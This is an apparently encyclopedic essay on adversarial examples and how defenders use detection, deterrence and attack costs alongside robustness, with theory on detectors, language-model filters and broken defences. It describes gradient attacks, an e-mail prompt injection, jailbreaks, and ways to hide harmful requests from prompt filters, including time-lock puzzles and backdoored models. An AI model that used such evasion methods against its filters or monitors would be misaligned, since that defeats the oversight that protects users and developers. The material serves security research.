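# Detection, deterrence and attack costs as alternatives to robustness against adversarial examples

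## Adversarial examples and the choices open to a defender

An adversarial example is an input deliberately built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. The best-known ones are photographs with changes too faint for people to notice that cause an image classifier (a model that assigns labels to pictures) to mislabel them. Spam worded to slip past a filter and text that gets a chatbot to break its developer's rules are also adversarial examples. A robust model would behave correctly on every input an attacker may submit. More than a decade of research has not produced reliably robust models, so defenders also try to detect attacks, plant decoys, punish attackers or make attacks expensive.

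### An image and a mailbox

In the standard illustration, a classifier correctly labels a photograph "panda", but labels it "gibbon" after someone adds a faint pattern, although a person still sees the same panda. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows this example, which comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The classifier was GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time. The pattern changed no pixel value by more than 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

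In a prompt injection against a language model, instructions hidden in material that the model reads turn it against its user's intent. For example, suppose an assistant reads its user's e-mail and drafts replies. An outsider could send the user a message with a passage telling the assistant to forward private correspondence to a strange address, and the assistant might comply. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, and the input makes the model give help that its developer has forbidden. A jailbreak is universal if it works across most requests in a domain, such as questions about making a certain class of weapon.

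The term "adversarial example" has widened to include cases like the e-mail, which is not a slightly altered version of anything. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term for images with imperceptible changes, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines it that way. Goodfellow, who coined the term while helping with the 2013 paper, preferred a wider definition in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), covering any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. Under this definition the attempt may fail, so attacks can be measured by their attack success rate, the share of attempts or of target tasks on which an attack works.

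### Following the gradient to an error

A network learns by small corrections. The training program measures the network's error with a loss function J, works out how J would change if each internal weight moved slightly (this set of slopes is the gradient), and shifts the weights so that J falls. An attacker can run the same calculation with the weights fixed and the image free to move:

1. Take an image x that the model labels correctly as y.
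2. Compute the gradient of J with respect to the pixels. For each pixel it shows whether brightening or darkening raises the loss.
3. Shift every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), where θ stands for the model's weights.
4. Give x′ to the model. If the label is still right, repeat with smaller steps, and pull back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value.

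Goodfellow and colleagues named the single-step attack the fast gradient sign method. Repeating the step finds better attacks, according to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). An attacker who wants a particular wrong label lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

The perturbation bound, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated measure of distance. Here the measure is the largest change to any one pixel; for an e-mail it might be the number of altered words. The bound lets researchers assume that the right answer has stayed the same, so they can score the model without having a person label every altered picture. Real attackers often have no reason to stay within it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who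 streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and must get past an automatic copyright check. The streamer can crop the picture because viewers will happily put up with it.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes suffice because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a model multiplies each of 100,000 inputs by a weight of average size 0.01 and sums the results (the figures are invented). Shifting one input by 0.007 changes the sum by about 0.00007, but shifting every input by that amount, each in the direction that raises the sum, increases it by 7. In general, shifting n inputs by ε each changes the sum by up to ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even if each pixel changes only slightly. Random noise has less effect because its contributions mostly cancel out. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much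 noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right, whereas far smaller changes chosen by optimisation reduced its accuracy to zero.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Research on adversarial examples began with spam filtering and considered the attacker's costs from the start. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game between a classifier and a spammer. Each change to a message has a cost to the spammer, because a message disguised heavily enough no longer sells anything. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through, then makes them only if they cost less than getting through is worth.

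That spammer knew the filter completely. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied one who has to learn about it by experiment. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages and simulated a spammer who sends variants to a test account and watches which ones arrive. The median number of test messages ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the spammer tried. In more than half the runs, the attack cost of the resulting disguise was at most 17% above the minimum possible. These figures exclude the runs in which the search never got started, 16% for one filter and 28% for the other. A defender can try to increase the number of test messages a spammer needs.

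*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) introduced the use of gradients to evade classifiers. Its target was a detector, a component that flags or rejects inputs it judges to be part of an attack. This detector looked for malicious PDF files by counting keywords, which an attacker can easily add but can hardly remove. With the false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs that a detector wrongly flags) held at 0.5%, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade until the researchers noticed that their search was stalling where the gradient was close to zero. When they added a term that pulled the search towards the features of harmless files, the networks' advantage shrank, which showed that much of the apparent robustness had come from a weakness in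 the attack.

Later in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues did the same to deep networks for image recognition, with changes that people could hardly see. They altered varied photographs so that AlexNet, then a state-of-the-art classifier, labelled every one "ostrich".

### What the attacker knows, and who moves last

An attacker can compute a gradient directly only with white-box access, which means being able to see the model's internals. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" for very different situations. Some attackers can send unlimited queries and see the model's probabilities, while others see only a label or cannot send any queries before the attack.

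Secrecy offers limited protection because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. An attacker can train a stand-in model, find inputs that fool it, and use them against the target. Biggio and colleagues gave their simulated attacker only 100 sample files, labelled by the target detector, and the attack worked nearly as often as with full knowledge. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field, notes that a stand-in also lets attackers target models that have no usable gradient, such as decision trees. Transfer rates vary widely. Across six digit classifiers, Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made for one model caused error rates of 2% to 87% on another. Attackers improve their odds by fooling several stand-ins at once. In an experiment that Goodfellow reproduces, images built using only four networks left a fifth with an accuracy between 0% and 6%.

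Stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones to identify an attack in progress. It cannot detect the preparation of an attacker who trains a substitute model on separate data, because that attacker sends the target no queries until the attack itself.

Whether the attacker or the defender moves first matters as much as the attacker's access. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if the attacker has to commit first, the attack method yields a fixed population of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. Usually, though, a company releases its model and defences first, and attackers then study both for as long as they like. They can mount an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence, for instance by running the gradient search through the detector and the classifier together. Carlini and Wagner broke many published detectors with such attacks.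 A low success rate for old, fixed attacks is therefore poor evidence of safety. It may reflect only what Goodfellow calls gradient masking, where a defence hides the useful gradient without correcting the model's errors, so that examples transferred from another model still work.

### One mistake, used without limit

Ordinary testing assumes that inputs arrive independently. Goodfellow observed that attackers break this assumption, because once they have found an input that the model gets wrong, they can submit it repeatedly. A classifier that errs on one photograph in 10,000 is 99.99% accurate in ordinary testing, but it fails every time if an attacker finds one of those photographs and sends nothing else.

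Average accuracy is a bad guide to security. If two models make equally many errors, Goodfellow would choose the one whose errors are harder to find or worth less to an attacker. A defender can work on these economic properties without removing any errors.

### When an attack pays

The economics of crime offers a way to put them together. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, proposed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. For a gain Y, a chance of conviction p and a penalty f, Becker writes the expected utility as p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y). For somebody indifferent to risk this comes down to Y − p·f. Attacks on models often fail, and they cost something to mount, so an adaptation needs a chance of success and a cost. An attack then pays when

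s·V > C + d·L

where s is the chance of success, V the gain, C the cost (including the attacker's time), d the chance of being caught and L the penalty.

The defensive strategies change different terms of this inequality. Robustness and detectors that block what they flag both lower s. Identification raises d, for example through know-your-customer checks, which tie an account to a real person or organisation. Sanctions such as fines, prosecution or the loss of an account raise L. Deterrence discourages attacks through the prospect of being caught and penalised, so it depends on the product d·L. Cost-imposition raises C, the money, time, queries or accounts that an attacker needs to succeed. A honeypot, which is a decoy weakness or target, raises d when attackers expose themselves by using it and raises C when they waste effort on it.

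In this example, a fraudster sends forged documents to a bank's automatic checking system. The figures are invented and are in dollars per attempt, with V = 1,000 throughout. Each later row differs from the first in only one term.

| What the defender changes | Values | s·V | C + d·L | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | s = 0.20, C = 50, d = 0.05, L = 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| A more robust model halves the success rate | s = 0.10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
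| A detector stops three in four forgeries that would have worked | s = 0.05 | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| Identity checks make the sender easier to trace | d = 0.20 | 200 | 250 | −50 |
| The penalty doubles | L = 2,000 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Fees and delays make each attempt dearer | C = 175 | 200 | 225 | −25 |

Doubling the penalty achieves little here because the fraudster is rarely caught. With d at 0.20, the same doubling would add 200 dollars to the expected cost instead of 50, and with d at zero it would add nothing. The value of a successful forgery, V, matters just as much. The attack breaks even at s = (C + d·L)/V, which is 10% in the starting case. If each forgery were worth 100,000 dollars, the bank would have to push the success rate below 0.1% through robustness alone.

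Reuse changes the calculation again, because the attacker pays for the search only once. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes a criminal's return as profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and developing the attack. Suppose the fraudster spends 5,000 dollars to find a forgery that works nine times in ten and costs 10 dollars to send, with d and L as at the start. Each use then brings in 840 dollars on average, so it takes six uses to recover the cost of the search. If the bank recognises the forgery after three uses and blocks it, the fraudster loses money, even though the bank's model was wrong nearly every time. Detection can therefore be useful even when it comes too late to stop the first attack.

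Developers can estimate s and C by using a red team, people who attack a system so that its owner can measure the defences. They learn little about d and L this way, because a red team has permission and fears no penalty. The inequality also omits the drawbacks of the defences themselves. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.5% turns away 5,000 of every million harmless requests. Robustness can also reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Goodfellow calculated that one hardened image classifier with this drawback was a better choice than the ordinary version only if attacks made up at least about 7.1% of its inputs.

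The inequality describes some attackers badly. Penalties do little to deter a government's own hackers, people beyond the reach of the courts, or someone committed enough to a cause to accept prison. For these attackers, d·L is close to zero, or V is so large that no realistic penalty offsets it. Carlini and colleagues limit their model to attackers who want money, and list curiosity, ideology, espionage and national security among the other motives.

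Other attackers have almost no costs. Somebody who copies a published jailbreak doesn't have to search for one, and somebody who has a copy of the model can look for errors without anyone counting the queries. With C near zero and little fear of being caught, an attack is profitable even at a very low success rate. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to make attacks on ordinary software cheaper too, by doing work that once required skilled people. They note that an error rate of 1% or 10% in the automated work reduces the attacker's return by only that much.

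The hardest attacker to defend against is one who needs to succeed only once, for instance to obtain dangerous instructions that nobody can take back. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Blocking the input or closing the account after a success is too late, so detection helps against this attacker only if it stops the attempts before one succeeds.

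## What mathematical results say about prevention and detection

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why every known classifier has adversarial examples. A robust classifier may not exist. If one does, finding it may take too much training data or too much computing time, or researchers may not have found the right training method yet. There are theorems about the first three possibilities, but they all concern idealised data, so their value for real systems depends on how well photographs or text fit the assumptions.

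### Why errors are never far away in high dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, chose a task simple enough to analyse completely. The classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, where the spheres have radii 1 and 1.3 in a space of 500 dimensions. They trained a small neural network on 50 million points, tested it on 20 million more and found no errors. Yet a gradient search from random points on the inner sphere reached misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

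In 500 dimensions, nearly all of a unit sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. If a model misclassifies 1% of the surface, the errors are farthest from other points on average when they form a single cap around a pole. One coordinate of a random point roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√500, or 0.045, so a cap covering 1% of the surface begins only 0.10 above the equator, and a typical point is about 0.10 away from an error. In general, a model with accuracy p in n dimensions has an average distance to the nearest error of at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. To double the distance from 0.10, the model would have to cut its error rate from 1% to under two in a million.

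This bound assumes data spread evenly over a sphere. It holds for any model that makes errors but not for one that makes none, and one of the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained reached a perfect boundary. Bubeck and colleagues note that measuring a point's distance from the centre is another way to solve the task. Gilmer and colleagues also concluded that adversarial examples on the sphere are ordinary errors, with no sign of tampering for a detector to find, because most errors of a reasonably accurate model lie next to a correctly classified point.

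Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved similar bounds for much more varied data. An image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where an even spread has density 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and a random image from it. With probability at least

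1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

the classifier either gets that image wrong or errs on some input within Euclidean distance ε of it (the square root of the summed squared changes).

Whether these results apply to a class depends on how concentrated it is. By a related theorem in the same paper, at least one image in the class has an adversarial example at ε = 10 if the class fills more than about 2 × 10⁻¹³⁷ of the cube. Even slight concentration can put a class below that threshold. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a cube with sides only 1% shorter than the full one has about 10⁻⁶⁵⁷ of its volume, and the theorem doesn't cover a class confined to it. If all the classes shared that smaller cube, one could rescale it and apply the theorem again, so concentration helps a defender mainly when the classes occupy separate small regions.

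Photographs are highly concentrated, since neighbouring pixels tend to match. Shafahi and colleagues compared two standard datasets of almost equal dimension. They enlarged the handwritten digits of MNIST to 3,136 values per image, while the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 have 3,072. Classifiers for the photographs were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), so the researchers concluded that image complexity mattered more than dimension. Gilmer and colleagues also found that their sphere bound did not carry over to MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so it was much less robust than geometry alone required.

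### Human vision as a counterexample

People recognise photographs accurately, and small changes to the pixels rarely mislead them. Bubeck and colleagues took this as evidence that robust image classifiers exist. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what must be true of images if people are robust and the geometric theorems are also correct. They proved that if a classifier has an error rate of at most δ under changes of size ε, then at least one class has 1 − δ of its probability inside a region of volume at most C·exp(−nε), where C depends on the classifier. Robustness is therefore possible only if at least one class is concentrated in a tiny part of the space.

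Concentrating each class in a small region does not ensure that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same region. A robust classifier exists if each class stays almost entirely outside the other classes' regions even after those regions are expanded by 2ε in every direction. The proof does not give a general way to find that classifier. Pal and colleagues gave an example on the sphere in which the density of one class rises without limit near a single point. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee in this case, and a flat cut through the sphere separates the two classes robustly.

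The argument from human vision has limits. Researchers choose perturbation bounds so that people will not notice the change, which makes people robust to it almost by design. Human vision also does not show how much data or computation a machine would need. It is still strong evidence against reading the geometric theorems as proofs about photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry and not as a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

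### The price in accuracy, data and computing time

Even where a robust classifier exists, it may have to be less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task on which no classifier can be both robust and very accurate, however much data it learns from. Each input has a label, +1 or −1, with one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a small number η times the label, plus random noise with standard deviation 1, so it is almost useless alone.

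Combined, the weak features predict the label well. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, their average lies 0.03 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that relies on the average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.06 moves the average to 0.03 on the wrong side, making the classifier wrong more than 99% of the time. The same shift hardly changes the strong feature, which is +1 or −1.

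Designing the classifier more carefully does not avoid the problem. An attacked input usually has a correct strong feature and weak features that point to the wrong class. It looks exactly like an unattacked input from the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong, and 5% of unattacked inputs have a wrong strong feature. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unattacked inputs can misclassify at most a fifth of that 5%, so it has to follow the weak features at least four times in five when the two kinds of feature disagree in this way. Under attack the weak features are misleading, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. The limit is 76% for a classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack.

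The theorem assumes that the robust feature does not predict the label perfectly. It is not known whether this is true of photographs, although Tsipras and colleagues found that robust training on full image datasets lowered ordinary accuracy. In reply to the argument from human vision, they noted that models outscore people on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

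Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how many training examples a robust classifier needs in a simple model. The two classes are round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, placed so that a single labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy. For a classifier to resist a change of ε in every coordinate, the number of examples must grow roughly in proportion to ε²√d, whatever the learning algorithm. One example gives only a rough estimate of the direction from one cloud to the other. The small errors in the estimate's coordinates cancel out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can change every coordinate of an input so that they add up.

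The number of extra training examples that robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where every value is either black or white, linear classifiers again need many more examples, but rounding each value to black or white before classifying removes that need. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and robust training had reached about 90% accuracy under attack on them. On CIFAR-10, a network that resisted attacks on its entire training set had only 47% accuracy under attack on new images, which is consistent with a shortage of data.

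Bubeck and colleagues doubted that a lack of data was the main obstacle to learning robust classifiers. They proved that if robust classifiers exist for a family of tasks, the number of examples needed to learn one grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. Their method scores each candidate against worst-case changes to the training examples and keeps the best. With 2^d candidates, the number of examples needed is proportional to d, but all 2^d candidates must be scored.

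They then constructed a task for which a broad class of algorithms cannot efficiently learn a robust classifier. A simple linear rule classifies ordinary inputs well, and a classifier that withstands large changes exists. But the information needed for robust classification lies in a randomly chosen set of directions, where both classes closely resemble Gaussian noise. An algorithm that learns from averages over the data, as most standard methods do, needs exponentially many averages to find it. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, strengthened the result by proving that learning a robust classifier for such a task is hard under a standard cryptographic assumption.

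Computational hardness can also favour the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) presents problems on which adversarial examples exist but an attacker with limited computing power cannot find them. These problems are all artificial, and human vision is again a reason for caution. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, points out that if people are robust to small changes in natural images, some efficient process must produce that robustness.

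### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's main result is a proof that, if computing time is ignored, a detector's advantage over a robust classifier amounts to a factor of two in the perturbation bound. Many researchers had turned to detectors because noticing that something is wrong with an input seems easier than working out its correct label.

The proof compares two kinds of system. A classifier f has to give every input a label. A detector, as Tramèr uses the word, labels the inputs it accepts and answers ⊥ for those it rejects. Let x be a random input with true label y, and let d(x, x̂) be the distance between x and an altered input x̂. Three quantities measure failure:

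- The risk is the probability that f(x) ≠ y. For a detector, rejecting a clean input counts as an error.
- The robust risk of a classifier at distance ε is the probability that some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has f(x̂) ≠ y.
- The robust risk with detection at distance ε is the probability that f(x) ≠ y, or that some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε receives a label that is neither y nor ⊥.

Given a detector that is robust at distance ε, Tramèr builds a classifier that is robust at ε/2. On receiving a possibly altered input x̂, the classifier does the following:

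1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts it, output the detector's label.
2. Otherwise, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the detector's label for that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on x, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search in step 2 is sure to find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may come across a different accepted input x′ first. By the triangle inequality,

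d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

Within that distance the detector returns only y or ⊥, and it did not reject x′, so it labels x′ as y. The classifier is therefore correct wherever the detector is robust, and its robust risk at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's robust risk with detection at ε. Its ordinary risk is also no higher than the detector's, because it uses the detector's label for every clean input that the detector does not reject.

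Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message, so 010 becomes 000. In general, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. A clean image corresponds to a valid message, and the attacker's change to the flipped bits.

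The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector at ε. The detector runs the classifier on x̂ and searches for an input within ε/2 of x̂ that the classifier labels differently. It rejects x̂ if one exists and otherwise accepts the label. Suppose an attacker moved x by up to ε and got a wrong label past this detector. The classifier would then have to give that wrong label to every input within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x and x̂. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust on x. However, a classifier with 79% robust accuracy yields a detector that may reject or mislabel up to 21% of clean inputs.

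### Checking the claims of fourteen detectors

Tramèr gives an example using CIFAR-10. Suppose researchers announce a detector with 90% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, meaning that the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Few readers would know whether to believe this. By the theorem, however, the detector yields a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255. That would be a breakthrough in robust classification, because the best known classifier at that distance, without extra training data, had a robust accuracy of about 79% at the time.

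The new classifier is too slow to run, because step 2 means searching every image within 4/255 of the input, which nobody can do for a neural network. Tramèr argues that a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy would still be almost as surprising as a fast one, because researchers knew of no way to turn extra computing time into robustness. Data seemed to be the bottleneck, since adversarial training already reached 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images.

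Newer theory weakens this answer somewhat. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved, under several cryptographic assumptions, that for some generative tasks a defence that uses more computation after receiving the input is strictly stronger than every defence with a fixed, published model. The result does not cover image classifiers like those in Tramèr's comparison, but it shows that in at least some settings this extra computation can improve robustness. Tramèr's slow classifier also needs extra computation after it receives the input.

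Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper reported only separate error rates, Tramèr added the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the ordinary error rate, and treated the sum as an upper limit on the robust risk. Twelve detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Miller and colleagues claimed a robust accuracy of 75% for a CIFAR-10 detector at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. This implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best result was 30%. Raghuram and colleagues claimed the equivalent of at least 74% on MNIST at a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to change an image that much can replace one digit with another. The other two detectors, by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues, implied nothing beyond the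 state of the art.

None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Most tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke a number of them with adaptive attacks. Tramèr says that the reduction cannot prove a detector's claims false. It shows how much else would have to be true for those claims to hold, and readers can make this check before anyone has designed an attack.

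Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven for each input, gave a cleaner comparison. The best certified classifier for CIFAR-10 had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the figures were 33% and 32%. This close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because any classifier that is in fact robust could be certified with unlimited computing time. The certified detector also runs efficiently, unlike the detector in Tramèr's converse theorem.

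The reduction extends some of the earlier limits to detectors. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a detector with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy if the attacker can shift each feature by 0.12 instead of 0.06. (Tramèr's text says the distance is halved, but the theorem implies it is doubled.) The data requirement of Schmidt and colleagues also extends to detectors. The computational hardness results do not, because a fast detector would imply only a slow classifier, which those results do not rule out.

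Robust risk with detection also assigns no loss to rejecting an altered input. Shafahi and colleagues had noted that a classifier with a "don't know" option can escape their bounds, but that an attacker could still degrade it by pushing images into that category. An attack that makes a self-driving car refuse to read a road sign has succeeded. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) therefore defines a loss for rejection that can depend on how much the input was altered, and scores the system by whichever is worse, the wrong labels or the rejections.

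### Filters around a language model

A developer who cannot make a language model refuse every harmful request may put a filter in front of it, ideally one that takes much less compute to run than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, asked whether such a filter is always possible. In their set-up, the developer does not trust the model but can query it while training the filter. The filter must then decide whether to let each prompt through without full access to the model's internals. It must also accept nearly all prompts from some varied source of innocent prompts, so it cannot reject everything.

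Ball and colleagues' answer relies on cryptographic time-lock puzzles. The sender can lock a message quickly, but anyone else needs a set amount of computing time to open it, and using many processors at once does not help. Cryptographers have proposed such puzzles since 1996, and their security rests on unproved assumptions. Ball and colleagues imagine a harmful request locked in a puzzle and disguised as an ordinary prompt. A model that runs for long enough can open the puzzle and act on the request, but a much faster filter cannot tell that the prompt contains anything hidden. If time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for it that no filter running significantly faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones.

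The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that any model in use is one of them, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that theirs behaves in a contrived way. They reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial weaknesses turn into real ones, and cite the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016 through a flaw once regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The analogy is a reason to keep looking for such weaknesses, but it does not show that they are common. The theorem rules out a guarantee for low-compute filters that would hold for every model, but such a filter can still stop the attacks that people actually send to a particular model.

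This theorem does not cover filters as strong as the model, since they would have time to solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues set such filters aside on practical grounds. They argue that a developer with a trustworthy filter that capable could use it in place of the untrusted model, and that a filter that powerful would itself need to be made safe. This is not a proof, and a developer might well be willing to pay for a second model trained for the narrower job of judging requests.

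Two further theorems cover stronger prompt filters, including any that run in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size). Both require a model that cooperates with the attacker. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key; in the other, the model has a public key that attackers can use to encrypt requests. Both theorems need only weaker and more common cryptographic assumptions, but they describe a model with a deliberate back door rather than an honest model that somebody has tricked.

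A filter on outputs can examine the answer as well as the prompt, so it has more information. Ball and colleagues proved that for every language model, there is a second model with a similar running time whose answers are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can tell from the first model's answers. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model. The proof again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and it applies where harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They agree that an output filter is trivial to construct if harm is easy to recognise in the text, as with an explicit recipe for a weapon.

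Another result concerns filters that rewrite a prompt before passing it on. The proof relies on watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that survive editing. If a watermark can withstand every kind of edit the filter may make, a harmful request can survive the rewriting too. The theorems cover filters that work outside the model, so they don't rule out monitors that read its internal computations while it runs.

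### Sequences of queries, users and costs

Tramèr's reduction requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. The usual measure for adversarial patches, which counts the pixels in a contiguous altered area, does not satisfy it, and Tramèr left that case open. A jailbreak usually has no harmless original prompt to measure distance from.

The theorems of Tramèr and of Ball and colleagues concern the success rate s in the attacker's inequality, s·V > C + d·L. They do not limit how far a defender can raise the attacker's cost C, the chance of being caught d or the penalty L. They also do not limit what a defender can learn from a series of attempts, although stateful detection, which relies on such a series, has a formal trade-off of its own.

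A detector that can always be beaten can still slow some attackers considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every hundred altered versions of any photograph gets past a detector with a wrong label, and the detector rejects the rest. Its robust accuracy with detection is zero, because every photograph has an altered version that works. An attacker with a copy of the detector can search in private and submit only a version that works. An attacker who has to try versions at random on the live system will meet 99 rejections on average before the first success. If the defender closes an account after ten rejections, this attacker needs ten or eleven accounts on average, and each closed account leaves the defender with a record of the attempts.

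## Attack experiments on image classifiers and detectors

The theorems do not settle how well a particular defence protects a real classifier, so researchers test defences by attacking them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, but to show that it succeeds, its designer has to show that no attack can work. Surviving an experiment shows only that a defence resisted the attacks researchers tried.

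### Training on attacked images

Where ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images, adversarial training minimises the average loss after an attacker has changed each image as harmfully as the perturbation bound allows:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where δ changes no pixel by more than ε

Here x is an image with label y, δ is the attacker's change, f_θ is the network with weights θ, L is the loss and E is the average over the training data. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a neural network, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small gradient steps. For each image, the program starts from a random change within the bound and typically takes ten steps. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

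Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that an iteration of adversarial training takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. The result also depends on the attack used in training, because the network never learns to resist harmful changes that the attack misses.

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine papers argued that their methods withstood white-box attacks. Only two defences, both forms of adversarial training, did about as well as reported. The stronger one, by Madry and colleagues, classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255).

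### Defences that hid the gradient

The other seven defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they masked the gradient without removing the errors. Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and one partially, staying within the perturbation bounds that the defenses' designers had chosen.

Thermometer encoding causes shattered gradients, which are gradients that do not exist or are wrong. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so the attacker has no slope to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally to get its output, but replaced the encoding with a smooth ramp when they calculated the gradient. The resulting gradients were only approximate, but following them over many steps produced adversarial examples. The designers had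 reported 50% accuracy under attack for the encoding alone and 80% in combination with adversarial training, but the new attack reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. The combination was less robust than adversarial training alone, because the network had trained against an attack that did not get around the encoding.

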